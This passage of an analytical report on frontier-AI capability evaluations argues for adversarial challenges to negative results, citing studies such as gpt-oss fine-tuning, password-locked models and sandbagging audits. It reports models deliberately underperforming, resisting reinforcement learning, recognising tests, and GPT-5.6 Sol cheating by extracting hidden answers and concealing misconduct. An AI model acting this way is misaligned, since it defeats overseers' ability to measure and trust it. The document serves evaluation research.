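| Enough attempts and computing power | The model succeeds rarely, or only after long work | The score is still rising at the largest budget tried |
| Refusals removed | The model could answer but declines to | Transcripts contain refusals, or a version trained not to refuse scores much higher |
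| Fine-tuning on the task | The model has an ability that ordinary prompts do not bring out | A few worked examples produce a large gain |
| Positive control | The test would miss the ability in any model | A model known to have the ability also fails |
| Reading the transcripts | Something other than a lack of ability ended the attempt | Tools crash, time runs out, or the model misreads the task |
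| Scoring rule | The model did the task but the grader did not count it | Another reasonable rule gives a different verdict |

### Tools, instructions and attempts

The Naptime experiment, in which GPT-4 Turbo's score on buffer-overflow tasks rose from 5% to 71%, also allows a direct comparison between better tools and more attempts. Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's security research team Project Zero, first repeated the original test from Meta's CyberSecEval 2 benchmark. In that test, the model saw a whole program and had to reply with an input that would exploit the flaw, without first writing out any reasoning. In the new version, the model could reason over up to 16 steps and use tools to browse the code, run Python scripts, watch the program in a debugger and submit an answer for automatic checking.

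The table gives average scores on the buffer-overflow tasks, where 1.00 is a full solution to every task.

| Model | Original prompt, 1 attempt | Original prompt, 20 attempts | New tools, 1 attempt | New tools, 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.99 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.26 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.04 | 0.21 |

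Repeated runs of the original prompt produced only partial successes. A model could earn half marks by producing an input whose length fell in a narrow range, so Glazunov and Brand expected scores to level off at about 0.50 however many attempts they allowed. With the tools, GPT-4 Turbo scored above that level in a single attempt.

The instructions were a separate problem, because neither version told the model that it had to exploit a vulnerability. Judging by the transcripts, this seemed to hold the smaller models back. When Glazunov and Brand added one sentence stating this requirement, Gemini 1.5 Flash's score after 20 attempts rose from 0.26 to 0.72.

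The tools barely improved GPT-3.5 Turbo's performance. A model has to chain several tool calls reliably before it can benefit from the tools, and smaller models often failed at this. An elaborate scaffold can therefore hide what a weaker model can do, which is a reason to try a simple set-up as well.

The gains also varied with the task. On a second set of problems, where the model had to make a program crash, GPT-4 Turbo's score on a single attempt was 0.32 with the original prompt and 0.36 with the new tools. After 20 attempts, the scores were 0.42 and 0.76. A reviewer can't apply a standard correction for weak scaffolding, because the size of the gap depends on the model, the task and the number of attempts. The gap can be very large. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic papers on AI capabilities, cites 2024 work by METR that found differences in elicitation mattered much more than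 differences between versions of a model on certain multi-step tasks.

Testers can judge whether they have allowed enough attempts by plotting the score against the number of attempts and checking whether the score is still rising. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues did this in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) for gpt-oss, a model whose weights OpenAI planned to publish. They fitted a curve and estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional-level hacking challenge to solve 75% of them at least once. A well-resourced attacker searching open-source code in private might be able to make that many attempts, but someone trying to stay unnoticed on a live system probably could not. Whether testers have allowed enough attempts therefore depends on which attacker the safety claim is about.

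### Refusals and fine-tuning

The 367-attempt estimate comes from a larger study of how dangerous gpt-oss could become after release. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone with the skill can retrain the model, and the developer can't withdraw them. Wallace and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, therefore simulated an attacker with strong technical skills and a computing budget of a million dollars or more. They tried to make the model as capable as they could in biology and cybersecurity, to see whether it would reach OpenAI's "High" threshold. In biology, a model reaches that threshold if it gives beginners meaningful help in creating known threats.

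The researchers first trained gpt-oss to stop refusing, using reinforcement learning to reward it for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell almost to 0% while its general abilities held up. The effect was clearest on a set of long-answer questions about the stages of creating a biological threat. The released model scored zero because it refused to answer, so its score gave no information about what it knew. The retrained model scored higher than the human expert baseline of about 20%.

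The researchers next trained gpt-oss on the dangerous subjects themselves. For biology, they let it browse the web during training and collected several specialist datasets. They also had another model insert errors into published laboratory procedures for gpt-oss to find, because it was furthest behind experts at finding faults. Its scores rose substantially on many biology tests, but it still fell short of the experts at debugging procedures. On OpenAI's own tests, it scored one point higher than o3, an earlier OpenAI model, on one measure and lower on the others. On four tests from SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, the two models scored about the same on average.

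Training on 264 hacking challenges made much less difference. Scores on the professional-level challenges rose slightly, by less than the margin of error, and none of the other methods the researchers tried added more than four percentage points. Their explanation was that most of the improvement in biology came from ending refusals and from web browsing, but gpt-oss had never refused the hacking tasks, and browsing helped it make progress only 4% of the time.

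According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed this work and concluded that the model did not reach High in either area. The negative result is much stronger evidence than one from the released model would have been, since few attackers have OpenAI's training methods. It still has gaps, several of which Wallace and colleagues list. The training data were limited and contained no real undiscovered software flaws, the scaffolding was simple, and nobody tried restoring the hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. The argument also relies heavily on the comparison with o3, which OpenAI had judged below High. If that judgement was wrong, the finding about gpt-oss could be wrong for the same reason.

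A study like this assumes that fine-tuning brings out abilities the model already has. To test that assumption, researchers need models with hidden abilities that they know about. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) created such models for *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*. They trained models to perform well only when the prompt contained a password and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. They then tried to recover the hidden performance without the password.

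On tasks that call for a long answer, such as writing code, training on a single good worked example was often enough to recover most of the hidden ability. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples. Training on one type of problem also restored performance on others, even some that the researchers had locked with a different password. When testers had only poor examples but could recognise a good answer, reinforcement learning still recovered most of the ability, unless those examples were too poor.

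The quality of the examples mattered more than their number. When the examples were often wrong or hard for the model to imitate, performance stayed below its true level no matter how many the researchers used. On one task, explaining the mistake in a piece of code, fine-tuning left performance well below that level even with good examples. The models were small by current standards, and the researchers had not designed them to resist retraining.

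### Positive controls

Password-locked models are positive controls for one elicitation method, but the whole test needs one too. Testers should put a model that has the capability through the same procedure, with the same tools, time limits and grader, and see whether it passes.

Human scores are a partial substitute. In the virus example, biologists solve about 60 of the 100 problems, which shows that the problems have answers. This doesn't show that the testing software presents the problems to a model properly, or that the grader recognises a correct answer in the form a model would give.

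One of the cybersecurity tests in the gpt-oss study had no control to show that it could detect the skill it was meant to measure. The test used five simulated computer networks, and every model scored 0% without hints. Wallace and colleagues expected that a professional could solve all five, but they had no human scores. Some success with hints suggests that the networks were working, but nobody showed that a model with the necessary skill would succeed without hints. The zeros could therefore mean either that the models lacked the skill or that the test was bad at detecting it. In biology, the study used o3 as its comparison, although a better control was available in ChatGPT Agent, which OpenAI was already treating as High capability in that area.

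Controls are scarce because few or no models are supposed to have the capabilities in question, and a small number of controls can only loosely bound a test's miss rate. If a test detects the capability in ten out of ten controls, the upper confidence bound on its miss rate is still 26%, by the same formula that applies to clean results. The controls also need to be close to the threshold, where a test is most likely to miss a capable model.

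When no existing model has the capability, testers can train a model to have it, or choose one with a related harmless skill, and check that the test detects what the model can do. Either check can reveal a broken tool or grader, but gives only a rough idea of how often the test would miss the dangerous capability itself.

### Reading the transcripts

A transcript records everything the model wrote and did during an attempt. Reading the transcripts of a sample of failed attempts is often the easiest check, and it can reveal problems that nobody thought to look for.

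When Wallace and colleagues examined why gpt-oss failed hacking tasks, they found few gaps in its knowledge of hacking. The model misjudged how long its tools were allowed to run, wasted time on slow commands, made errors in calling tools, and abandoned promising approaches too early. They counted these as weaknesses in its general ability to carry out long tasks. That is reasonable if the concern is a model working alone. But a human attacker watching it could tell it to keep going or fix a badly formed command, so some of these failures are weak evidence of what the model could help someone do.

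Testers should rerun failures that have nothing to do with ability, and exclude them from the count until they do. If the software turned out to have cut off 30 of the 88 failed answers in the virus example, the model would have solved 12 of 70 valid problems instead of 12 of 100. The score would still be well below the 40% warning level, but the upper confidence bound would be higher.

Transcripts can also expose successes that don't count. Glazunov and Brand noticed that some of their program-crashing tasks had an unintended solution much easier than the intended one. After they removed it, GPT-4 Turbo's score over 20 attempts with the tools fell from 0.76 to 0.55.

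Developers sometimes reject their own negative results after a check of this kind. Anthropic tested whether Claude Opus 4.6 could misbehave so rarely that the misbehavior would not show up in testing but would still occur in wide use. The company concluded that it had clearly failed to bring out the model's ability and that the result was of doubtful value. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* records that when METR asked about the score, Anthropic confirmed that it was low. Without Anthropic's warning, readers would probably have found the low score reassuring.

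### The scoring rule

A test of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol shows how much a verdict can depend on scoring. METR (2026) tried to measure the model's "50% time horizon", which is the time a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. According to a Transformer news article, *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR used over 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day.

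The model cheated more often than any other public model that METR had tested with the same scaffold. METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR calculated the time horizon under three rules.

| Treatment of attempts that involved cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
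|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

Transformer points out that under the usual rule, the model is roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. If cheating counts as success, the estimate is at least 24 times as high and far outside the range in which METR considers its tasks reliable. Excluding the cheating attempts removes all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, which is why the second interval is so wide.

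METR does not regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement, but it still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was below OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement. It based this on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities, which suggested that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. The conclusion may well be right, but the time-horizon test adds little support for it. METR's test of an earlier model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, produced a more useful estimate of 2 hours 42 minutes, with a range from 75 to 350 minutes. A decision-maker can use that range because even its upper end is informative.

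The usual rule of counting cheating as failure makes sense for comparing models, since it gives no credit for breaking the rules, but it is less suitable for showing that a capability is absent. A model that finds the answer key has not shown whether it can do the task, so counting the attempt as a failure biases the result towards finding no capability. It is better to repair the environment and run the task again. Rewording the prompts and task instructions may also help, because METR thinks they influence how often a model cheats. The cheating might even count as a success if the safety claim were about breaking into computer systems, where finding hidden files and exploiting bugs are useful skills.

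Smaller choices have similar effects. Kaur notes that a grader which also flags borderline answers will record harm more often, so fewer clean trials are needed for equally strong evidence that the model lacks the capability. Such a grader also raises more false alarms. Testers should set the grading rule before they see the results and, where the choice is debatable, report the verdict under each reasonable version.

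### Models that underperform on purpose

The checks described so far mostly deal with accidental failures. Sandbagging is harder to detect because a model that deliberately gives wrong answers can produce a transcript that looks like honest failure.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested whether investigators could tell models that sandbag, or deliberately underperform, from honest ones. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, ran the study with the research organisation FAR.AI and Anthropic. One team prepared five models, training two to underperform on certain tests and leaving the other three honest. It also gave some models odd but harmless habits that might arouse suspicion. A second team, which didn't know which models were which, had to identify the sandbaggers.

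In the first phase, the investigators had 160 person-hours. They read transcripts, tried different prompts and used probes, which are tools for detecting signs of deception in a model's internal activity. They classified one of the five models correctly. They flagged all three honest models, and the only model they declared fit for release was sandbagging. The probes gave some useful signals but also false alarms, and the investigators did not trust them enough to rely on them.

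In the second phase, they had another 80 person-hours and could train the models. They caught the sandbagger they had missed, but finished with only two of the five right, which is still worse than guessing.

The training worked much better than those scores suggest. Training on a single correct example of how to answer a test question restored the full performance of both sandbagging models. The investigators ran out of time to try this on the hacking test where the second model was holding back, but a later analysis indicated that they would probably have caught it if they had. Detection was difficult because the same training sometimes raised the scores of honest models too, so a higher score did not prove that a model had been sandbagging.

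That ambiguity matters less to someone judging a claim of inability. They need to know how well the model can perform, so they can take the higher score whatever caused the lower one. But if they are also deciding how far to trust the model in other ways, they need to know whether it was sandbagging.

The study is too small to give a detection rate, since it involved only ten models, five of them from a practice round, and one team of investigators. Its sandbagging models may also differ from any that arise on their own. Their makers trained them directly to underperform, so the models didn't need to reason about it in writing, where a monitor might have noticed. On the other hand, Taylor and colleagues warn that retraining may work more readily on these models than on ones that underperform in pursuit of their own goals.

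### Tests that the model recognises

A model can sandbag selectively only if it can tell a test from real use. Evaluation awareness can also distort results without any plan to deceive, if a model behaves better when it recognises a test. More testing may not help. Kaur considers a model that adopts a single policy once it infers that it is under test. All the results then depend on that choice, so combining many tests can't reveal more about the model than the choice itself does.

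METR's main disagreement with Anthropic in March 2026 was on this point. Anthropic had written a report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 would commit sabotage, meaning it would act on its own in ways that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. The report relied partly on an *alignment assessment*, a set of tests of whether the model has harmful goals. Such tests concern what a model is inclined to do rather than what it can do. But one of the report's four main supporting claims was about capability, namely that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide harmful goals from an alignment assessment.

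METR rated its agreement with that claim as "Uncertain". Anthropic had argued that generating fresh test scenarios for every run largely dealt with the risk. METR expected the model to recognise that these scenarios were artificial, and considered the results not very informative unless Anthropic studied how often this happened and how it affected behaviour. METR knew of some less serious misbehaviour that the assessment had missed, which made it more plausible that it had missed other problems. METR also objected that the evidence about the model's ability to conceal its reasoning did not come from strong elicitation methods such as reinforcement learning or fine-tuning.

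METR withheld its agreement from this one claim, but it agreed with Anthropic's overall conclusion that the risk of catastrophe from sabotage by Opus 4.6 was "very low but not negligible". It said it was more confident because the model had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. Real use is valuable evidence because it doesn't depend on an artificial scenario, but reviewers who have to decide before release don't have it. METR reviewed two versions of Anthropic's report and made the same main criticism of both. It recommends reading its review of the first, from 11 February, because that review covers the report as originally received.

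METR's review found a weakness in the evidence about capability. Anthropic's case that Opus 4.6 could not replace a junior researcher rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees. At first, three said that the model could likely be made to do so within three months, and two said that it already could. All five changed their answers after Anthropic followed up with them, so the final count was zero. METR thought that the follow-up might have pressured them, and doubted that a small survey would reliably catch a dangerous new ability.

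In METR's work on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model cheated, concealed misconduct and reasoned about the test environment. METR took some comfort from how easily people could see this, since it suggested that OpenAI would detect worse tendencies too. If later models misbehaved much less, METR might become more worried, because those models could have learned to avoid detection. A clean transcript is therefore ambiguous as well. Outsiders can't resolve this ambiguity with tests before release, and METR thinks that resolving it would take deep access to the developer's internal systems.

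### How far training can settle the matter

The fine-tuning check that Clymer and colleagues recommend also addresses worries about sandbagging, since testers do not have to detect a hidden ability if they can train the model until it shows it. The password-locked models and the UK audit support this, since a single good example was often enough in both cases to undo most or all of the underperformance.

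Reinforcement learning now looks less dependable than it did in 2024. In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) built models that successfully resisted it on biosecurity and AI research tasks while performing normally elsewhere. Reinforcement learning can reinforce only what a model tries, so it cannot strengthen good answers that the model never attempts. Training on worked examples quickly recovered the hidden abilities, and monitoring could detect the resistance. The researchers had trained these models to resist, and the study does not show that any released model has done the same. Still, developers who rely on reinforcement learning to measure dangerous capabilities, as OpenAI mostly did with gpt-oss, have good reason to try training on worked examples as well.

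In the UK audit, worked examples from one test did not bring out abilities that a model was hiding on another, whereas Greenblatt and colleagues had found that the benefits of such examples carried over widely. The difference may be due to the UK team's efforts to make its models hard to catch. A cautious developer should assume that the benefits won't carry over and prepare correct examples for every kind of test it relies on. This is expensive for long tasks, which the investigators in the audit also ran out of time to cover.

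Nobody can write examples of skills that people lack, such as finding the new kinds of security flaw that Barnett and Thiergart mention. Few people could correctly demonstrate the work behind Anthropic's CB-2 threshold, and few should be asked to. The method therefore works best for abilities that many people already have.

Training can also create an ability that wasn't there. If one example produces a large gain, the model probably had most of the skill already, but a gain that takes thousands of examples might be new learning. The distinction matters a great deal for a model the public can reach only through the developer's service, and for judging what a model could do on its own initiative. It doesn't matter for an open-weight model, since an attacker could do the same training.

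Barnett and Thiergart deny that tests can set an upper bound on what a model can do. METR was more optimistic in March 2026. It believed that testers could still build tests that set such a bound for current models, and it recommended that Anthropic replace its staff survey with a more rigorous process for ruling out dangerous capabilities. The experiments give some support to METR's view where people can write good examples and the developer is willing to train the model on them. Where either condition fails, a reviewer should treat a low score as showing only what the testers managed to get the model to do.

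## Deciding whether a negative result needs a challenger

A developer can run all of these checks on its own. The reason to bring in an adversarial advocate is that the developer may run the checks badly, or stop once it has the answer it wants, without anyone noticing. The argument has four premises:

1. The developer gains from a negative result.
2. People who write safety arguments tend to look for evidence that supports them.
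3. Missing a dangerous capability can cost far more than delaying a harmless model.
4. A positive result draws scrutiny because it has consequences, whereas a negative one lets work go on.

If all four conditions hold, mistakes in the developer's favour are more likely, more harmful and harder to spot than mistakes against it, so it may be worth paying someone to look for them.

### How well the premises hold up

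A negative result benefits the developer, which can release the model sooner and with cheaper safeguards. Developers don't always act on that incentive. Anthropic put Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections without proof that it needed them. In September 2026, Anthropic also raised its rating of the catastrophic risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", after disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity evaluations. But readers usually can't tell how much the incentive affected a given result. *Audit Cards* (2025) found that most evaluation reports omit important context, such as evaluators' conflicts of interest and how much access they had to the model.

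The evidence for bias comes mainly from older industries. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) describes a common complaint that safety case writers start by presuming a system is safe enough, then look for support and ignore contrary evidence. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, says researchers have shown that writing a safety case free of this bias is extremely difficult or even impossible. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, in *Safety Cases: An Impending Crisis?*, reject some criticisms of safety cases but call this one credible.

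The two kinds of mistake also harm different people. The developer bears much of the loss from a needless delay, while the public would bear most of the harm from a biological attack. Even an honest developer therefore has reason to accept more risk than the public would.

Anthropic's staff survey on Claude Opus 4.6 shows how uneven scrutiny can arise without bad faith. In its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), METR criticises the company for following up only with the five employees whose answers implied higher risk. If another employee had misread the question and underrated the model, nobody would have questioned that answer. METR also learned that one of the five never directly answered the question, although Anthropic had reported that no participant thought the model met the threshold. METR saw no sign that Anthropic had put strong pressure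 on anyone, but it received only summaries of the follow-up conversations.

Security certification has a related problem. *SoK* (2026) examines evaluations under the Common Criteria, a scheme for certifying the security of IT products. A successful connection between two devices shows that they can connect, but when a device correctly refuses an encrypted connection, the evaluator may see only that the link closed, not why. Negative claims are therefore harder to stage, judge and document than positive ones, yet both carry the same weight in the certificate.

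### The 2025 criticism of companies' reports

Stein-Perlman (2025), in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, reviewed published results from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and complained mainly that the companies usually did not explain why their results, many of which looked strong, indicated safety.

Claude Sonnet 4 is a good example. Anthropic released it in May 2025 with Opus 4, the larger model whose weapons-related capabilities it could not rule out. The company said that Sonnet 4 remained below the thresholds of concern and did not need the same protections. It published scores and many thresholds, but mostly did not explain what the thresholds meant or which tests the verdict depended on. It repeatedly noted that Sonnet 4 was less capable than Opus 4. That comparison doesn't help much, because Opus 4 might have been well over the threshold, and a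 somewhat weaker model could then be over it too.

OpenAI left a similar gap when it judged its o3 model to be below its High threshold for biology without explaining why or what result would have changed that judgment. The model matched or clearly beat human experts on three of four biology tests. OpenAI described the fourth as "reaching saturation", the point at which models score so highly that a test can no longer tell them apart.

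Google DeepMind published Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores on six multiple-choice tests without human scores. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) added expert scores in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* and found that the model beat the experts on three tests and plausibly matched them on the others. The comparison favors the model on one test because the experts took it in a harder format.

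Reed and colleagues also compared all three companies' reports with STREAM, a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests. None of the reports stated concretely what evidence would overturn its conclusions. Reed and colleagues had chosen these companies because they published a lot of detail, so the rest of the industry was probably worse.

In one case, the choice of test format hid an improvement. OpenAI reported that o3 and the older o1 both scored 59% on a virology test in which the model picks a single correct answer. When the test's makers later required models to identify every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%.

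Stein-Perlman also complained about weak elicitation. On part of a test of AI research skills, Anthropic reported a score of 0.24 for Claude Sonnet 3.7, while METR had already got 0.51 from the previous version. Anthropic said its scores were not directly comparable with METR's. On another research test, Google DeepMind raised its model's score from about 0.15 to about 0.72 by giving the model several attempts. These examples show that companies can greatly underestimate a model, but Stein-Perlman calls them cherry-picked, so they don't show how often this happens.

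### Whether later reports answered it

Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 had much the same weakness. It argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Because models had saturated most of the company's tests of autonomy, the report relied mainly on the staff survey. The lowest answer available on the crucial question was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so an employee who thought the chance was 40% would have given the same answer as one who thought it was 1 in 1,000.

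METR (2026) agreed that the risk was very low but considered the published evidence inadequate to establish it. If it had seen only that evidence, it would probably have disagreed. It based its agreement on its own evaluations and on the absence of credible reports, after months of public use, that the model had automated a key field.

Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 is clearly better. It gives a benchmark of notable capability for each automated biology test and, for the two tests relevant to novel weapons, explains what the test measures and why that matters. Opus 5 exceeded a benchmark on both. On one, which involved modelling and designing RNA sequences, its average result was above the 75th percentile of 57 skilled human participants. Anthropic describes the skills in these tests as necessary but not sufficient for the dangerous work. The tests therefore no longer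 help to rule the capability out, although passing them doesn't show that the model is dangerous.

The negative verdict instead came from a comparison with Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic had judged to be below the threshold. Opus 5 did about as well as Mythos 5 or slightly better on the automated tests, but an early version of it did worse in a small experiment. The experiment gave a model 24 hours and $10,000 for a project to design 30 proteins that would bind to one target but not to a near-identical one. Mythos 5 delivered all 30. In one run, the early Opus 5 gave up on avoiding the second target and delivered 17 unranked designs. In another, it delivered nothing. It got stuck checking its own work both times.

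This is sounder reasoning than in the Sonnet 4 case, because if one model is below the threshold, any weaker model must be too. But the verdict then depends on the result for Mythos 5, which Anthropic had called a much less clear judgement than earlier ones. The experiment had only three runs, and a human supervisor might have told Opus 5 to stop checking and produce the designs. Anthropic conducted no expert red-teaming or trials with human participants for Opus 5, reasoning that it did not go beyond Mythos 5.

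OpenAI has dealt with the problem in cybersecurity by no longer relying on a negative claim. Its *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) describes the company's first general-purpose model with safeguards for High capability in that area. A developer that applies those safeguards doesn't have to prove they are unnecessary.

The complaint about unexplained thresholds is therefore partly out of date, at least for Anthropic's biology tests, but the complaint that the published results do not establish the conclusion still applies. Redwood Research, which studies risks from misaligned AI, similarly considers tests for covert misbehaviour weak because of evaluation awareness, possible sandbagging and poor elicitation.

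### The case against routine challenge

Reviewing a negative result takes up scarce experts' time and may delay a release. METR took about seven weeks to review one section of one Anthropic report. There is little evidence from older industries on whether such effort is worthwhile. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins mention many anecdotes of people questioning whether safety cases justify their substantial cost, and Habli and colleagues found very little research on whether the method as a whole works.

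Risk cases, which are formal arguments that a system is dangerous, have met resistance too. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) point out in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that authorities including Britain's Ministry of Defence considered and rejected them. But the people who first proposed risk cases meant them to replace safety cases, so that decision is less relevant to the proposal by Clymer and colleagues to use both.

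A deeper objection is that a challenger can always name another method that the testers didn't try. If tests cannot set an upper bound on ability, as Barnett and Thiergart (2024) believe, no negative result could ever satisfy such a challenger. Their paper *Declare and Justify* proposes that developers publish and justify the assumptions behind their evaluations. These assumptions largely match the premises of an inability argument. Outside experts would review the justifications, and development would stop if these were inadequate.

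Barnett and Thiergart see no clear way to justify these assumptions for a model acting on its own. Their rule, applied strictly to that risk, would stop development whatever the tests found. They might welcome that, but reviewing a particular result has little point if no result could pass.

A challenger should therefore have to name a way the test could have missed the capability, and a further test that would settle whether it did. "The tools timed out on 30 tasks, so run those again with a longer limit" meets this standard, but "Someone might find a better prompt" does not. Kaur similarly rejects the view that safety benchmarks are close to worthless, and argues that it is more useful to ask which claims they establish.

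A *defeater* is safety engineers' term for a specific reason why a step in an argument may fail. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) includes a table of defeaters for an example safety case. One is that the human scores used for comparison were noisy and the comparison reversed on two of five tasks. The developer could collect more human scores to see whether the reversals persist. Another is that two claims rely on the same type of stand-in test, so one flaw could undermine both. A differently designed test would address that.

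This standard is too strict for some objections. If a model can recognise tests and deliberately underperform, it is clear how the result could be wrong, but there may be no test that settles whether it is. Dismissing the objection would let the developer benefit from a problem that nobody has solved. The challenger should still record it, and the decision-maker can treat it as unresolved doubt.

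Challenges can also become a formality. Safety engineers use the term "paper safety" for safety cases that rubber-stamp a decision, and Feakins and colleagues worry that AI safety cases could do the same. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026), which proposes a method for restricting safety claims to what the tests support, warns that people could apply the method only where convenient, or adopt its vocabulary to look rigorous without doing the tests. Insisting on a further test helps because designing an experiment is harder than writing routine criticism.

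A successful challenge may be wrong. If it persuades a company that a harmless model is dangerous, users may wait longer for the model or lose access to legitimate uses such as biology research. The company's own positive results can also be wrong, for example when a model passes a test by using a shortcut the testers did not intend. Even a real capability may not be dangerous. Musheno argues in *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* that a capability becomes dangerous when it materially weakens a constraint on a credible route to harm.

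Challenging only negative results would bias decisions towards finding danger. That may be acceptable when missing a dangerous capability does far more harm than a false alarm, but a positive result that would lead to very expensive measures deserves a challenge too. The developer will usually challenge such a result without being asked.

Finally, many models are so far below a capability threshold that a negative result doesn't need a challenger. Clymer and colleagues give the example of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model that is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Later improvements in scaffolding could make any model more capable, but a large enough safety margin allows for this.

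### A rule for weighing the costs

Most of these considerations fit into one inequality. A challenge is worth having when

p·d·L > c + (1 − p)·f·A

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| p | Chance that the capability is present despite the negative result |
| d | Chance that the challenge finds the capability if it is present |
| L | Loss avoided by finding it |
| c | Cost of the review |
| f | Chance of a false alarm if the capability is absent |
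| A | Cost of a false alarm |

The left side is the expected benefit of the challenge and the right side is its expected cost. Rearranging gives the break-even value of p:

p = (c + f·A) / (d·L + f·A)

Suppose, with invented numbers in arbitrary units of cost, that d = 0.5, L = 1,000, c = 3, f = 0.1 and A = 20. The break-even value is 5/502, or about 1%. A decision-maker who was 98% sure that the capability was absent should still ask for a challenge. Changing one number at a time shows how much the answer depends on each:

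| Change to the invented example | Break-even p |
|---|---|
| No change | 1.0% |
| Loss avoided is 10,000 | 0.1% |
| Loss avoided is 100 | 9.6% |
| Challenge finds a hidden capability one time in ten | 4.9% |
| Half of harmless models produce a false alarm | 2.5% |
| Review costs 30 | 6.4% |

L is smaller than the full harm of a catastrophe, because a dangerous capability may never lead to an attack, and finding it prevents only the harm that the resulting safeguards would stop. The cost of those safeguards reduces L further. If the company would release the model unchanged whatever the challenger found, L is zero. The estimate of the detection rate d should also be conservative, because a challenger who uses the same methods as the developer will tend to miss the same things.

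Better testing can make a challenge unnecessary. Suppose the decision-maker puts the chance of the capability at 5% before testing. Sixty clean attempts on a test with a 20% chance of a serious flaw cut the odds by a factor of 4.2. This lowers p to about 1.2%, where a challenge is just worthwhile. If the developer first halves the chance of a flaw, the same 60 attempts lower p to about 0.7%, and a challenge is no longer worthwhile.

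The inequality compares a challenge only with accepting the result. A developer can also treat the model as though it had the capability without a challenge, as Anthropic does for CB-1. If A is also the loss from taking those precautions needlessly, this option is better than a challenge in the original example when p exceeds about 2.9%, so a challenge is the best choice only when p is between 1% and 2.9%. If A is 200 instead of 20, that range becomes 4.4% to 26%. A challenge is therefore most useful when precautions are too burdensome to take just in case.

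### Signs that a result needs a challenge

Nobody can estimate p to the nearest percentage point, and people may disagree about L by a factor of ten or more, so the rule is more useful for identifying which features of a result should prompt a challenge.

*Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) recommends independent assessment when consequences are severe, when assumptions are contested, or when an institution's incentives threaten credible review. The point about incentives applies to almost every developer that judges its own model, so it doesn't help to choose between results. More specific triggers do:

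| Trigger | Effect in the rule | What to look for |
|---|---|---|
| The model is close to the threshold | Raises p | The developer calls the judgement unclear, or has recently changed the threshold |
| The tests are saturated | Keeps p near its value before testing | The model scores near the maximum or passes the rule-out benchmark |
| The verdict relies on staff judgement | Raises p | A survey or general impression carries most of the argument |
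| The possible harm is severe | Raises L | The capability could contribute to mass deaths |
| The developer will publish the weights | Raises L | Nobody could withdraw the model or enforce new safeguards |

Anthropic, for example, changed the CB-2 threshold by rewording it. The blog post *Claude Opus 4.8* says the new version is strictly harder to cross, and objects that the system card presents the change as a clarification when Anthropic's own policy calls it a revision.

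A developer may report that a test is saturated and then omit that warning from a later report. For Claude Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic said that one set of biology tests was saturated and no longer a valid way to rule out the capability. Stein-Perlman notes that the Claude 4 report did not repeat this warning and said only that the models were below the threshold.

Clymer and colleagues recommend setting a lower acceptable probability for more severe outcomes, as aviation regulators do. They add that a developer can rely on monitoring for new scaffolding only if the model's weights are secure.

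Because the rule multiplies p by L, a single trigger is often not enough. A sensible default is to require a challenge when the evidence looks doubtful (the model is close to the threshold, the tests are saturated or the verdict relies on staff judgement) and the stakes are high (the harm is severe or the weights will be public). Anthropic's claim that Opus 4.6 could not automate research easily meets this test. A negative finding about GPT-2 would not meet it, even though OpenAI published the model's weights, because p is tiny.

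Developers can also save effort by choosing which model to have challenged. Anthropic describes Claude Sonnet 5 as no advance on its more capable models, so a challenge to the strongest of those could also cover Sonnet 5 if Sonnet 5 is weaker in the relevant skills. The case for Opus 5 relied on Mythos 5 being below the threshold, so a reviewer with time for only one challenge should have challenged Mythos 5.

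## Choosing the challenger and the terms of the review

A decision-maker who wants a negative result challenged can ask the developer's staff, outsiders who check the developer's reasoning, outsiders who run different tests, or an advocate who argues that the capability is present. Each is good at catching a different kind of mistake.

### Four kinds of challenger

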